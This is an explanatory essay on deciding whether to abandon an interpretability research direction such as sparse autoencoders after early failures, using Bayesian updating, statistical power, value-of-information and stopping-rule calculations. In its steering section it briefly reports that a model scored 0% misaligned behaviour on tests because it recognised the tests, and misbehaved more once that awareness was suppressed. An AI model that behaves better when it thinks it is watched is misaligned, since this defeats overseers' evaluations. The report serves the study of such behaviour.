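# When to abandon an interpretability research direction after early discouraging evidence

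## The question and the terms it needs

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and most other modern AI. Many of their methods disappoint at first. In a typical case, a team has spent six months on a method and the first serious test has gone badly, perhaps because a much simpler technique did the same job better. The team must then decide whether to continue as before, cut back by giving the work fewer people and less money, pause until some named condition holds (for instance, until someone repairs a known flaw in the method), or abandon the method for good. A team that pauses or abandons a method often pivots as well, moving the same people to a different one.

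Real decisions are less clear-cut than that. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they were "deprioritising" work on sparse autoencoders, a method for splitting a network's internal activity into readable parts. They said they were not committing to giving up on the method and could imagine returning to it after significant progress on its core problems. This is a conditional cut, but the condition is vague because they did not say how much progress would be enough.

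### What interpretability researchers look at

Developers design a training process that adjusts a neural network's weights, a very large set of numbers, until the network does its task well. They do not write the rules the network follows, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms that training produces. For example, one small network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, learned to add using a Fourier transform, that is, with sines and cosines, though nobody had programmed it to do so. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability that looks for such mechanisms. For Sharkey and colleagues, people understand a network's decision-making when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve another practical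 end, such as controlling it. An explanation that merely sounds right does not meet that definition, so explanations need to be tested.

A *neuron* in a neural network is one hidden unit, which outputs a single number, its *activation*, for each input. In the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, some neurons have a high activation when the picture contains a curve at a particular angle. Researchers also use "activations" for the list of numbers that a layer computes, and they treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension per number.

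A *feature* is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. The word has no settled definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three and tentatively favours defining a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably give its own neuron. Features often seem to correspond to *directions* in the space of activations. A direction is a fixed pattern across many numbers, and the pattern grows stronger as the property becomes more marked. The classic example comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a language model. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen".

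If every feature had its own neuron, a researcher could read a network one neuron at a time. But many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the most famous one responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation has been *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a network trained to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and lost the other three. When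 each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon, but the features then interfered with one another. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also shows up in each neighbour at about 0.31 of that strength (the cosine of 72 degrees). In the two features on the far side it shows up as a negative number, which the network's last step sets to zero. The remaining interference does little harm as long as two features are rarely present together.

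That result came from a toy model, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far it applied to real networks. Cammarata now disputes that superposition explains the early examples at all.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to try to undo superposition. It rewrites a model's activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary of features, and researchers label each entry by reading the passages that activate it. For a sentence about a shipwreck, a handful of entries might be active, including one that responds to ships in general and another that responds to disasters. It is hard to judge how good an SAE is because there is no list of a language model's true features to check the entries against.

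A *linear probe* is much simpler, but it needs labelled examples. To detect harmful requests, researchers label prompts as harmful or harmless, record the model's activations on each, and fit one weight per activation so that the weighted sum is high for harmful prompts and low for the rest. A probe detects only the labelled property, whereas an SAE may reveal something nobody thought to look for.

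*Steering* means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations, or subtracting one, while it runs. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes a case from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, because it had become good at recognising tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to derive a direction that tracked this awareness. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

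### Projects, directions and goals

A project is one bounded piece of work that tries to answer a question, such as whether sparse autoencoder (SAE) features can flag harmful requests in unfamiliar wording. A research direction is a method or hypothesis, such as SAEs, that people pursue over many projects. A goal is what the direction is for, such as being able to tell whether a model is deceiving its users.

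The DeepMind team ran roughly that project, and its SAE-based detectors did worse than linear probes. Researchers then disagreed about what the result was evidence against. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks, in an exchange with DeepMind's Neel Nanda, pointed out that the detectors relied on a small number of SAE features, so they might fail to beat an ordinary probe even if the SAE had split the activations perfectly. On that reading, the project refuted the hypothesis that detectors generalise better when they depend on few concepts, but it barely changed the case for SAEs. Marks also thought that when a method from outside interpretability wins, it usually shows that the whole field is less needed than people had supposed. Marks counted a linear probe as an outside method if researchers use it only to classify and never look at the direction it finds.

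Nanda answered that the size of the gap mattered. If SAEs had performed only slightly worse than the probes, Nanda would have been content. A wide gap suggested that the SAEs had missed the right concept, either because "harmful intent" is not one concept inside the model or because the SAEs were poor. Nanda added that the decision to cut back was never based on this project alone.

Much of this disagreement comes from differences in what people had expected of SAEs. Marks had treated them as a rough tool for grouping activations, and so had little to revise. But Marks granted that many others had hoped for an exhaustive and accurate account of a model, and that these people probably did need to update a lot. A project's failure counts against a research direction only by contradicting a prediction people made based on that direction, so someone who never made the prediction can reasonably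 keep their view.

Researchers can establish that link in advance by choosing a good *proxy task*, which is a measurable task on today's models where success would show progress towards the real goal. Google DeepMind proposes checking the choice by asking whether success on the task would actually make the team believe it had moved closer to the goal. The same check applies to failure, because a bad score gives little reason to lose confidence in the direction if a good score would not have raised it.

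The result of any one test bears even less on a goal than on a direction, because several directions can serve the same goal. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to decompose models completely into parts that people can understand. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that by December 2026 the team had shifted substantially towards work likely to help safety within about 18 months, such as tracing the causes of misbehaviour. The team still wants to know what goes on inside models, but it has changed how it plans to pursue that goal over the next year or two.

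### Two ways to be wrong

Premature abandonment means dropping a research direction that would have produced useful results, and overlong persistence means continuing with one that will not. Both waste research, but one is easier to notice than the other.

It is easier to tell that a team stayed with a research direction too long than that it dropped one too early, because nobody sees what the team would have found had it continued. Staying leaves a record of salaries, computing bills and papers that anyone can compare with the results. Google DeepMind's researchers, for example, could look back at their SAE work and write that the first six months had taught them little about the question that led them to start it.

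People and organisations repeat what has gone well, so they keep collecting information about options that looked good at first and stop collecting it about options that looked bad. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call the resulting bias the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never again sat on any stove lid, hot or cold. Suppose that ten research directions are all worth 50 on some scale, and that a noisy first test scores five of them at 60 and five at 40. A lab drops the five that scored 40. Further work on the other five lowers their estimate to the true value of 50, but the lab still estimates the dropped five at 40. Its average estimate is therefore 45, and its only remaining errors are underestimates.

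Denrell proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that this bias persists even when a learner samples the apparently worse option less often instead of abandoning it. Denrell and March show that slower or less exact learning protects promising options from an unlucky start. However, slower learning also makes people more likely to stay with options that start badly and remain bad in the long run.

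A field has an advantage over a single lab because another team may pick up what the first one dropped. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford researcher Christopher Potts (2025) gives several examples of dismissed fields that later succeeded. He recalls that people once mocked neural networks as a dead end and considered fields such as number theory and information theory irrelevant. He concludes that steering people away from a topic can do real damage. His examples show that confident dismissals can be wrong, but not how often, because he lists only successes and nobody keeps a list of the fields that people mocked and were right to leave. The same caution applies to individual neurons, which interpretability researchers had largely set aside by 2023. Researchers including Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability,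 Part 2*, have since taken them up again.

### What discouraging evidence looks like

The most common discouraging result is that a method performs worse than a *baseline*, the simplest existing method for the task. This evidence is concrete but narrow, since it concerns only the current version of the method on one task. A baseline comparison can also undermine earlier encouraging results. SAEs looked promising for spotting poor-quality datasets and misleading correlations in data until Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results with simple methods that used no SAE. They could not rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks.

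A *sanity check* is a test that a method must pass regardless of its intended use. One such check is to replace a network's weights with random numbers and run the explanation method again. If the explanations hardly change, they cannot have been describing what the network learned. Failing this check is more serious than losing to a baseline because it casts doubt on every explanation the method has produced. Even so, it may be a reason to repair the method rather than abandon it. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into splitting a network into parts, describing what the parts do, and testing the descriptions. When a test fails, the split may be wrong, or only the descriptions may be.

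A finding may also *fail to replicate*, meaning it does not appear again in another model, on other data or when other researchers look for it. Replication matters just as much for discouraging findings. Cammarata writes that the circuit (a group of connected neurons) first used to introduce superposition is the only one of its kind that its discoverers ever showed, and knows of no other published example.

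*Slow progress* is harder to interpret, because the team may be moving slowly or may only be using a poor measure. Google DeepMind's researchers spent much of 2024 trying to make SAEs reproduce the original activations more closely while using fewer features. The scores improved, but the team could not say what error would be low enough, or what a lower error meant for its intended uses of the method. Six months of results like these are weak evidence about the direction, but stronger evidence that the team needs a different measure.

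Finally, somebody may argue that the *aim is impossible*. Potts describes one version of this argument, in which faithful explanations grow more complex along with the systems they explain, until they are of no use to people. Potts replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up. The reply is right that networks are accessible, since a researcher can record and alter every number in them. It does not really answer the worry about complexity, because a person with perfect access to a system can still need an unreadably long account of it. How much the argument matters depends on how much understanding the goal requires. Robert Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours reports Nanda's view that the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability is probably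 dead. Nanda and the rest of the DeepMind team nevertheless expect a decent approximation to be enough for several important purposes, including detecting deceptive models.

Five kinds of evidence bear on when to abandon a direction. A team can use probability and decision theory to work out how much one bad result should lower its confidence and when another experiment is worth running, if it can supply the numbers. Controlled tests can establish whether a method currently works on a given task. Case histories from interpretability and neuroscience can show what became of abandoned directions, although the directions that were later revived are the most likely to be documented. Statistical studies of many projects can estimate what is lost on average by persisting and by switching, which is more useful to a funder than to a team with one method. The rules that interpretability teams have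 published record what experienced researchers now do, but it is mostly too early to know whether those rules lead to better decisions.

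## How much an early failure should lower confidence

How far a failed test should lower a team's confidence in a research direction depends mainly on how often good directions fail the same test. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, makes this exact. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A team that gives a direction a 20% chance of paying off puts the odds at 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. After a failure it multiplies those odds by a *likelihood ratio*:

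odds after = odds before × P(failure | direction good) / P(failure | direction bad)

An early failure should multiply the odds that a direction is good by the ratio P(failure | direction good) / P(failure | direction bad). The numerator is the probability that the test fails if the direction would succeed, and the denominator is the probability that it fails if the direction would not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, evidence enters the calculation only through this ratio. Two researchers who start from different odds can therefore agree on the factor by which one result should change those odds.

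How much an early failure should lower confidence depends on how likely a good direction was to fail the same test, compared with a bad one. A bad direction's chance of failing a serious test is usually close to 1, while a good direction's chance varies much more. Good directions often fail early too, because the first tools are crude or the first task suits the method badly.

Two failures that might look identical in a results table can lower confidence by different amounts. If a good direction fails a weak test 70% of the time and a bad one fails it 95% of the time, the ratio of those rates is 0.74, and a failure lowers confidence that the direction is good from 20% to about 16%. If a good direction fails a strong test 20% of the time and a bad one fails it 90% of the time, the ratio is 0.22, and a failure lowers confidence from 20% to about 5%.

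Passing the weak test would have raised confidence from 20% to 60%, because only 5% of bad directions pass it. But failing a test can be weak evidence against a method even when passing it would raise confidence a lot. Google DeepMind's team checks whether success on a proxy task would change their minds, but that check alone does not establish that failure should.

The 20% is only an illustration, and real starting odds are hard to find. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) gives a rare count. Of 141 hypotheses about structure inside AI models trained on biological data, about 70 were decisively negative, 30 were inconclusive, and roughly 10% passed the strictest check. A research direction is broader than one such hypothesis, so its chances may be better. A team that can only place its starting confidence between 10% and 40% can still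 use the rule, because a strong failure lowers that range to between about 2% and 13%.

### Several failures with one cause

If three weak tests fail independently, the team multiplies the odds by 0.74 three times, and confidence falls from 20% to about 9%. About five such failures would lower confidence as much as one failure on the strong test. But early failures are rarely independent, because a team tends to use the same tool throughout.

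Suppose the tool has a one-in-three chance of being mature enough for the job. With an immature tool, every test fails, whether the direction is good or bad. With a mature one, a good direction fails 10% of the time and a bad one 85%. Overall, a good direction then fails 70% of the time and a bad one 95%, as in the weak test. Three failures with the same tool leave confidence in the direction at about 16%, the same as after one failure. The second and third failures mostly lower confidence in the tool. Its chance of being mature drops from 33% to 26% after one failure and to 20% after three.

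| What the team has seen | Probability if the direction is good | Probability if it is bad | Likelihood ratio | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weak test failed | 70% | 95% | 0.74 | 16% |
| One strong test failed | 20% | 90% | 0.22 | 5% |
| Three weak tests failed independently | 34% | 86% | 0.40 | 9% |
| Three weak tests failed with one shared tool | 67% | 87% | 0.77 | 16% |

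Independence is a matter of degree. The philosopher François Claveau discusses two physics experiments, OPERA and ICARUS, that tested whether neutrinos could travel faster than light. They used different detectors but the same neutrino beam from CERN, so a fault in the beam could have affected both results, even though a fault in one detector could not. Similarly, if two interpretability teams test different models with the same published set of SAEs, a fault in the SAEs could affect both results. The degree of independence matters for anyone who, like Smith and colleagues, does not update strongly on any single negative result and looks at the run of results instead.

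Philosophers have found exceptions to the rule that independent evidence counts for more. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, set out in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, repeated agreement from one instrument is sometimes stronger evidence than agreement between two. The model assumes that an unreliable instrument gives reports unrelated to the truth, so consistent reports suggest that the instrument is working. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* allows instruments to be biased, or reliable but subject to random error, and finds that the exceptions become considerably rarer. An immature interpretability tool is closer to a biased instrument. It fails consistently, so consistent results from it are not evidence that it works.

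### What a failed test refutes

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued more than a century ago that a hypothesis yields predictions only when combined with assumptions about instruments and conditions. When a prediction fails, at least one member of the group is wrong, but "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts his example. The theory that light consists of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and Foucault's experiment showed the opposite. Duhem held that this refuted the combination of the theory and the other assumptions used in the derivation, and that physicists could have rebuilt a particle theory to fit the result if they had wanted to.

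An interpretability experiment usually tests five things at once: the hypothesis, the tool, the model under study, the data and the measure of success. Nanda gave two possible explanations for the poor performance of the SAE-based detectors. Either harmful intent is not one concept, which would be a problem with the hypothesis, or the SAEs were bad, which would be a problem with the tool. The model might also have been unusual, the labels might have been wrong, or the score might have been a poor guide to usefulness.

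With Bayes' rule, one can calculate how much a failed prediction should lower confidence in a theory and how much in the assumptions behind the prediction. The philosopher Dorling (1982) worked through a historical case in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*. Nineteenth-century astronomers found that Newton's theory did not fully account for the moon's gradual speeding-up, provided that effects such as tidal friction were negligible. Dorling gave the theory a prior probability of 90% and the assumption that these effects were negligible 60%. After the failed prediction, the theory's probability was 89.7% and the assumption's was about 0.3%. The theory's probability barely fell because, by Dorling's estimate, only about 2% of the belief in rival theories belonged to ones that could explain the moon's motion without giving up the assumption. Even if the assumption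 starts at 99%, above the theory, it falls to 16.5%, while the theory falls only to 75%.

Defenders of a disappointing method usually can't use this argument, because the rival hypothesis, that the method does not work, predicts the failure. Dorling makes a similar point about the social sciences, where plausible rival theories often readily predict the embarrassing result. In the example of the shared tool, one failure lowers confidence in both the direction and the tool by about a fifth, from 20% to 16% for the direction and from 33% to 26% for the tool.

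Another philosopher of science, Mayo, objects in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* that such reconstructions do not tell scientists which hypothesis to reject. Mayo argues that scientists often work out which one to reject by testing the auxiliary assumptions separately. The two approaches complement each other, because the calculation identifies which uncertainty matters most and a separate test can then reduce it.

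### Finding the part that failed

The most useful separate test is often a *positive control*, a case where researchers already know the answer and a working method should find it. Neuroscientists once tested their standard methods this way on a microprocessor. Suppose the team in the example runs a control after its first weak failure, and the control settles whether the tool is mature. If the tool fails the control, the original result was uninformative and confidence in the direction returns to 20%, but if it passes, confidence drops to about 3%. Two more failures with the same tool would instead have left confidence at 16%.

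In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), researchers trained SAEs on two layers of each of two small language models and labelled each feature with the next word or word-part it was most associated with. They then removed each feature's contribution and checked whether the model became worse at predicting that word in particular. Only 45% of 405 features passed. Either many labels were wrong or the test was missing real effects, so the researchers also tried the test on directions they had constructed to influence a chosen word. It detected 90% of these on the smaller model. On the larger model it often gave the wrong relative effect, which made the failures there much harder to interpret.

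Even 90% may overstate the test's sensitivity, since a direction built to have an effect is probably easier to detect than an ordinary feature. A different test, which switched on each of the same features where it was normally inactive, supported 65% of them. Some features therefore failed originally because of the particular test used.

Researchers can also test a tool on synthetic data whose true features they already know. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* and found that SAEs reconstructed the data well but recovered only 9% of the true features. Someone using an SAE to test whether a model represents harm as one concept could therefore attribute a negative result to the SAE rather than to the hypothesis. But the 9% figure should lower the confidence of someone deciding whether to keep working on SAEs, unless they have reason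 to think that a better version would fix the problem.

Repeating a failed test with a stronger tool or on a different model further narrows the possible causes of the failure, if only one thing changes at a time. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) reports a small positive result on one model with synthetic text and a negative one on another model with natural text. Because both the model and the text changed, either could explain the difference.

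The sanity check with random weights is one kind of *random baseline*, a test case with nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that several interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even in such cases. Its title comes from a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Comparison with a random baseline usually makes a success less impressive, but it can also show that an apparent failure is better than it looks. The 45% pass rate for SAE features seems poor on its own, but comparable features with different labels passed only 0.5% of the time.

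The measure behind an early failure also needs checking. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a check that uses a synthetic model with 16,384 known features to see whether an SAE's benchmark score rises with its true quality. If the score does not, a low result is little reason to give up on the SAE.

Researchers can use positive controls and random baselines to measure the probabilities in Bayes' rule instead of guessing them. Positive controls estimate how often a test comes back negative when there is something to find, and random baselines estimate how often it comes back negative when there is not. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) warns that such a rate changes with the conditions under which it is measured. A rate from familiar data may not hold on new data, so researchers should report which alternative they compared against and at what level.

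### Why "no effect found" may mean little

A test's *statistical power* is the probability that it detects a real effect of a given size. *Replication of null results* gives the standard example of a study with 80% power, which still misses a real effect 20% of the time. The numerator of the likelihood ratio is therefore one minus the power. At the usual 5% significance threshold, a study returns a null result 95% of the time when there is no effect. The ratio at 80% power is then 0.20/0.95, and a null result lowers confidence from 20% to 5%.

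A failure in a small study is much weaker evidence. Suppose a new detector is right 85% of the time and the old one 80%, and a team tests each on a separate set of 50 prompts. The chance of a statistically significant difference is only about 10%. If the team was 20% confident that the new detector was this much better, finding no significant difference should lower that confidence to 19%. The team would need about 900 prompts per detector for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

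According to *Why and how we should join the shift from significance testing*, around half of published papers across several fields wrongly conclude "no effect" from a non-significant result. A team also can't assume that its study has the average power for its field. In *Power-up*, Nord, Valton and colleagues (2017) reanalysed 730 neuroscience studies with a reported median power of 21% and found that power varied too much between subfields for one figure to describe them.

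An experiment can pass its positive controls and still be unable to detect the effect in question, because the control effect may be much larger. In *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a study of physiological responses, the controls passed and the analysis found no effect. A later calculation showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect.

To argue that an effect is absent, researchers can use an equivalence test, one of the methods Halsey (2025) recommends in *Saying 'no' with confidence*. They decide beforehand what size of effect would matter, then check whether the data rule out anything that large. Low statistical power is also an unlikely explanation for a large effect in the wrong direction. In the negative case from *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, removing a supposedly important group of components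 should have hurt the model more than removing random ones, but it hurt it less, by more than five standard deviations.

### When every failure is the tool's fault

A team that blames the tool after every failure is in effect setting P(failure | direction good) to 1, so no failure can lower its confidence. Mayo (1996), in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, notes that the philosopher Imre Lakatos conceded that scientists can defend any core theory by blaming suitable auxiliary hypotheses.

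It is sometimes right to blame a failed prediction on an auxiliary assumption instead of the main theory. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory, calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to explain the deviation, and found Neptune in 1846. They tried to explain Mercury's orbit the same way, but the planet they proposed, Vulcan, did not exist. Both proposals were respectable because astronomers could test them by looking for the planet where it was predicted to be. Blaming a failure on the SAE being too small is respectable in the same way if somebody then trains a larger one.

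Blaming an immature tool also becomes less plausible as failures accumulate. Suppose each new version of the tool has an independent one-in-three chance of being mature. A team can reasonably suspect the tool after each failure, but after ten failures with ten versions, its confidence in the direction should be about 1%. To stay at 20%, it would have to believe that none of the ten versions had any real chance of working.

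Fixing predictions in advance stops a team from claiming afterwards that it never expected success. But the prediction still depends on several assumptions, and after a failure the team can sincerely come to doubt that a sound research direction would have produced the predicted result. Smith and colleagues expected detectors built on a few SAE features to generalise well, and after the disappointing result they became less confident in the argument behind that expectation. That revision may have been correct, but it also weakened the result as evidence against SAEs.

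Fixing the analysis in advance stops a team from picking a favourable answer, but the verdict can still depend heavily on which analysis the team chose. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) set out a pre-registered grid of 18,480 defensible ways to look for one circuit in GPT-2 small. The flip rate, a measure of how often the resulting claim changed with the analysis, was 0.73, and it was still 0.57 when the claim left out the circuit's size.

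Advance commitment works better when it also covers the excuses a team might make for a failure. Before the test, the team can write down how likely the test is to fail even if the direction is good, which control would show that the tool works, and how many repairs it will attempt if that control fails. A team that put the first figure at 70% can't later dismiss a failure as almost certain anyway. If the figure is 95%, the team has acknowledged, before spending money on the test, that it would learn almost nothing about the direction from a failure.

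## When one more experiment is worth its cost

Whether to run another test depends on how confident the team is in the direction, how valuable success would be, what resources the test would take, and what else the team could do with its time.

Decision theorists rate a test by its *expected value of sample information*, which is how much better the team's decision will turn out, on average, if it sees the result before choosing. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer popularised the calculation in the 1960s, and Ronald Howard published a general theory of information value in 1966. For each possible result, the team works out which option would then be best and what that option would be worth. It averages these values, weighting each by the probability of the result, and subtracts the value of its best option today:

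value of test = Σ P(result) × (value of best option given result) − (value of best option now)

A test is worth running if the expected benefit of using its result to decide what to do next exceeds its cost. If the team would choose the same option whatever the result, that benefit is zero, however interesting the result might be. A team should therefore stop testing when no test it has the resources to run could change what it does next.

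Suppose a team gives a direction a 20% chance of being good. Pursuing it fully takes effort worth 15 and produces results worth 100 if the direction is good and nothing if it is bad. The team's best alternative is worth 8. Pursuing the direction without further testing is worth 0.20 × 100 − 15 = 5, which is less than 8, so the team appears better off with the alternative.

Now add a test that costs 1 and comes back promising for 80% of good directions and 10% of bad ones. The team will see a promising result 24% of the time. Its confidence then rises to 67%, and pursuit is worth 51.7. The other 76% of the time, it takes the alternative:

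0.24 × 51.7 + 0.76 × 8 − 1 = 17.5

Testing first is worth more than twice as much as dropping the direction untested, because the team pays the 15 only after good news.

If the test fails, confidence falls to about 5%. A second test is still barely worth running, with an expected value of 8.06 against 8 for taking the alternative immediately. A success would raise confidence to 31%, and pursuing the direction is better than the alternative whenever confidence is above 23%. After two failures, confidence is about 1.2%, and even a success would raise it only to 9%. The team would take the alternative whatever the result, so a third test isn't worth running.

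| Results so far | Confidence | Confidence if the next test succeeds | Value of stopping now | Value with one more test | Value with more tests allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 67% | 8 | 17.5 | 19.8 |
| One failure | 5% | 31% | 8 | 8.06 | 9.7 |
| Two failures | 1.2% | 9% | 8 | 7.0 | 7.4 |

The last column accounts for a team's option to keep testing for as long as that is worthwhile. After two failures, two successes in a row would raise confidence to 44%, enough to justify pursuing the direction, but the chance of that is below 2%, so the team should still stop. This will sometimes be a mistake, since a good direction fails its first two tests 4% of the time. Even under the best policy, a team will abandon some good directions, because the testing needed to avoid this entirely would outweigh the benefit.

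These figures assume that the two tests' errors are independent. Suppose instead that, half the time, the problem that made a good direction fail the first test, such as a faulty tool, also makes it fail the second. A success after one failure then raises confidence to only 18%, which is too low to justify pursuing the direction, so the team should stop after the first failure or change the tool.

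The first test is worth running even if the starting confidence is quite uncertain. It raises the expected value from 8 to 11.1 at a starting confidence of 10%, and from 25 to 30.3 at 40%. The second test's margin of 0.06 is far smaller than the error in any of the inputs. The payoff is the hardest input to estimate, because nobody knows how many months of work a successful interpretability method would be worth. A commenter on *Value of Information: Four Examples* argues that this kind of calculation assumes a complete model of the possibilities, and that people cannot predict results well enough to have one before their first piece of research.

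### Stopping after a run of results

A team that cannot put a figure on the payoff can decide instead how often it is willing to be wrong. The statistician Abraham Wald built a stopping rule on this idea, the sequential probability ratio test, which Wald (1945) set out in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. The team chooses α, the acceptable chance of pursuing a bad direction, and β, the acceptable chance of dropping a good one. It starts with a ratio of 1 and multiplies it by the likelihood ratio of each test result. Then it follows three instructions:

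- pursue the direction if the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α
- drop it if the ratio falls to β/(1 − α)
- otherwise, run another test.

With α at 5% and β at 10%, the team pursues the direction if the ratio reaches 18 and drops it if the ratio falls to 0.105. In the example above, a promising result multiplies the ratio by 8 and a failure multiplies it by 0.22. Two straight failures bring it to 0.049, so the team drops the direction. One result of each kind leaves it at 1.8, so the team runs another experiment. If the team will accept only a 1% chance of dropping a good direction, it needs four straight failures before dropping it. Two researchers who disagree about how many failures are enough may therefore agree on the evidence and disagree only about how bad it would be to drop a good direction.

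Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates at least as low as those of the sequential probability ratio test needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. The proof requires two exactly specified hypotheses, and the standard setting assumes independent draws from one unchanging source. "This direction is good" is not an exact hypothesis, because it covers everything from a slight improvement to a breakthrough. Researchers also change the tool and the task between tests, so each time they have to guess again how much a result should shift the odds.

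Clinical trials have a planned end, which allows a different calculation. Partway through, statisticians can ask whether the trial still has a reasonable chance of success and stop it for *futility* if not, as happened in a trial of brain stimulation for depression. The usual measure is *conditional power*, the probability of a statistically significant benefit at the end given the results so far:

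conditional power = Φ( (z√t + θ(1 − t) − 1.96) / √(1 − t) )

Here t is the fraction of the data already collected, z is the effect so far divided by its standard error, and θ is the value of z the team expects at the end. The usual threshold for significance is 1.96, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

Conditional power depends heavily on θ, the assumed treatment effect. *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials* (Ortega‐Villa, Grieco and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a trial with 85% power whose z-score is only 0.3 at the halfway point. Its conditional power is 36% if the treatment works as well as originally hoped, but about 1% if the current trend continues. The paper recommends using the originally hoped-for effect in the main calculation because early trends are so noisy. With that effect, a trial with 90% power that stops whenever conditional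 power falls to 20% misses a real effect at most 12.5% of the time, even with continuous monitoring. If the calculation uses the current trend instead, the trial misses a real effect 31% of the time with six evenly spaced looks.

In the lung cancer trial LUME-Lung 2, the monitoring board recommended stopping enrolment when about half the planned events had been recorded, but the later analysis found a statistically significant benefit. At the time of the decision, conditional power was 10% under the current trend, below the 20% guideline, but 62% under the original hypothesis. The interim analysis also relied on the trial doctors' own assessments of disease progression, whereas the final one used a central review, and chance may have played a part in the different results.

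*Reverse conditional power* does not require choosing θ. It is the proportion of narrowly successful trials that would have looked at least this bad at the interim point. The formula from Ortega‐Villa and colleagues gives about 19% for LUME-Lung 2, far above the 2.5% at which they suggest stopping. A research team can make the same comparison informally by asking how many of the methods that eventually worked looked this bad after six months.

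Clinical trials can be futile in two ways. A trial of blood-thinning drugs for COVID-19 outpatients recorded only five relevant events among 558 patients, too few to show whether the drugs worked. An HIV vaccine trial had enough data to answer its question, and the vaccine's estimated efficacy was 6%. Both kinds of futility justify ending a study, but only the second is evidence against the treatment.

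Futility rules suit a single project with a fixed dataset and one measure of success. A research direction has no planned final sample, and its supporters can always propose another project.

### Choosing among several directions

The alternative worth 8 was a convenient fiction. A team usually has to choose among several directions, all of them uncertain. The economist Martin Weitzman solved a simple version known as *Pandora's box*. Each closed box holds a prize of unknown value, opening a box costs something, and the player may keep only one prize. Weitzman's solution gives each box a *reservation value* σ, the sure prize that would make a player indifferent to opening it:

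E[max(v − σ, 0)] = c

Here v is the unknown prize and c is the cost of opening the box. The left side is the average amount by which the prize exceeds σ, counting zero when it does not. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) explains that the best policy is to open boxes in descending order of reservation value and stop when the best prize found exceeds the reservation value of every unopened box.

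The best option to try first can differ from the one you would choose if you could try only one. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, give an example in which the player already has a prize of 10 and can open two more boxes at a cost of 1 each. Box 1 has a half chance of holding 14, and box 2 has a one-in-five chance of holding 18. Box 1 is the better choice if the player can open only one. But the reservation values are 12 for box 1 and 13 for box 2, so the player should open box 2 first. If it doesn't hold the 18, the player still has the prize of 10 and can open box 1.

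The direction in the worked example has a reservation value of 47.5 if the team can run only one test. The team should therefore test it before settling for any alternative worth less than 47.5, even though pursuing it without testing it is worth only 5. After one failure the reservation value falls to about 8.5, and after two it is below zero.

The *Gittins index* extends this idea to options that reveal themselves gradually, as research does. For a direction in its current state s, imagine that the team can stop at any time and collect a sure payoff α. The best achievable value is then

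V(s; α) = max{ α, r(s) + γ E[V(s′; α)] }

where r(s) is the immediate reward (or cost, if negative) of one more step, s′ is the state after that step, and γ is a discount for delay. The index is the smallest α at which stopping is as good as continuing. The best policy is always to work on the direction with the highest index. A team can calculate each index without looking at the other directions, which makes an otherwise enormous planning problem manageable.

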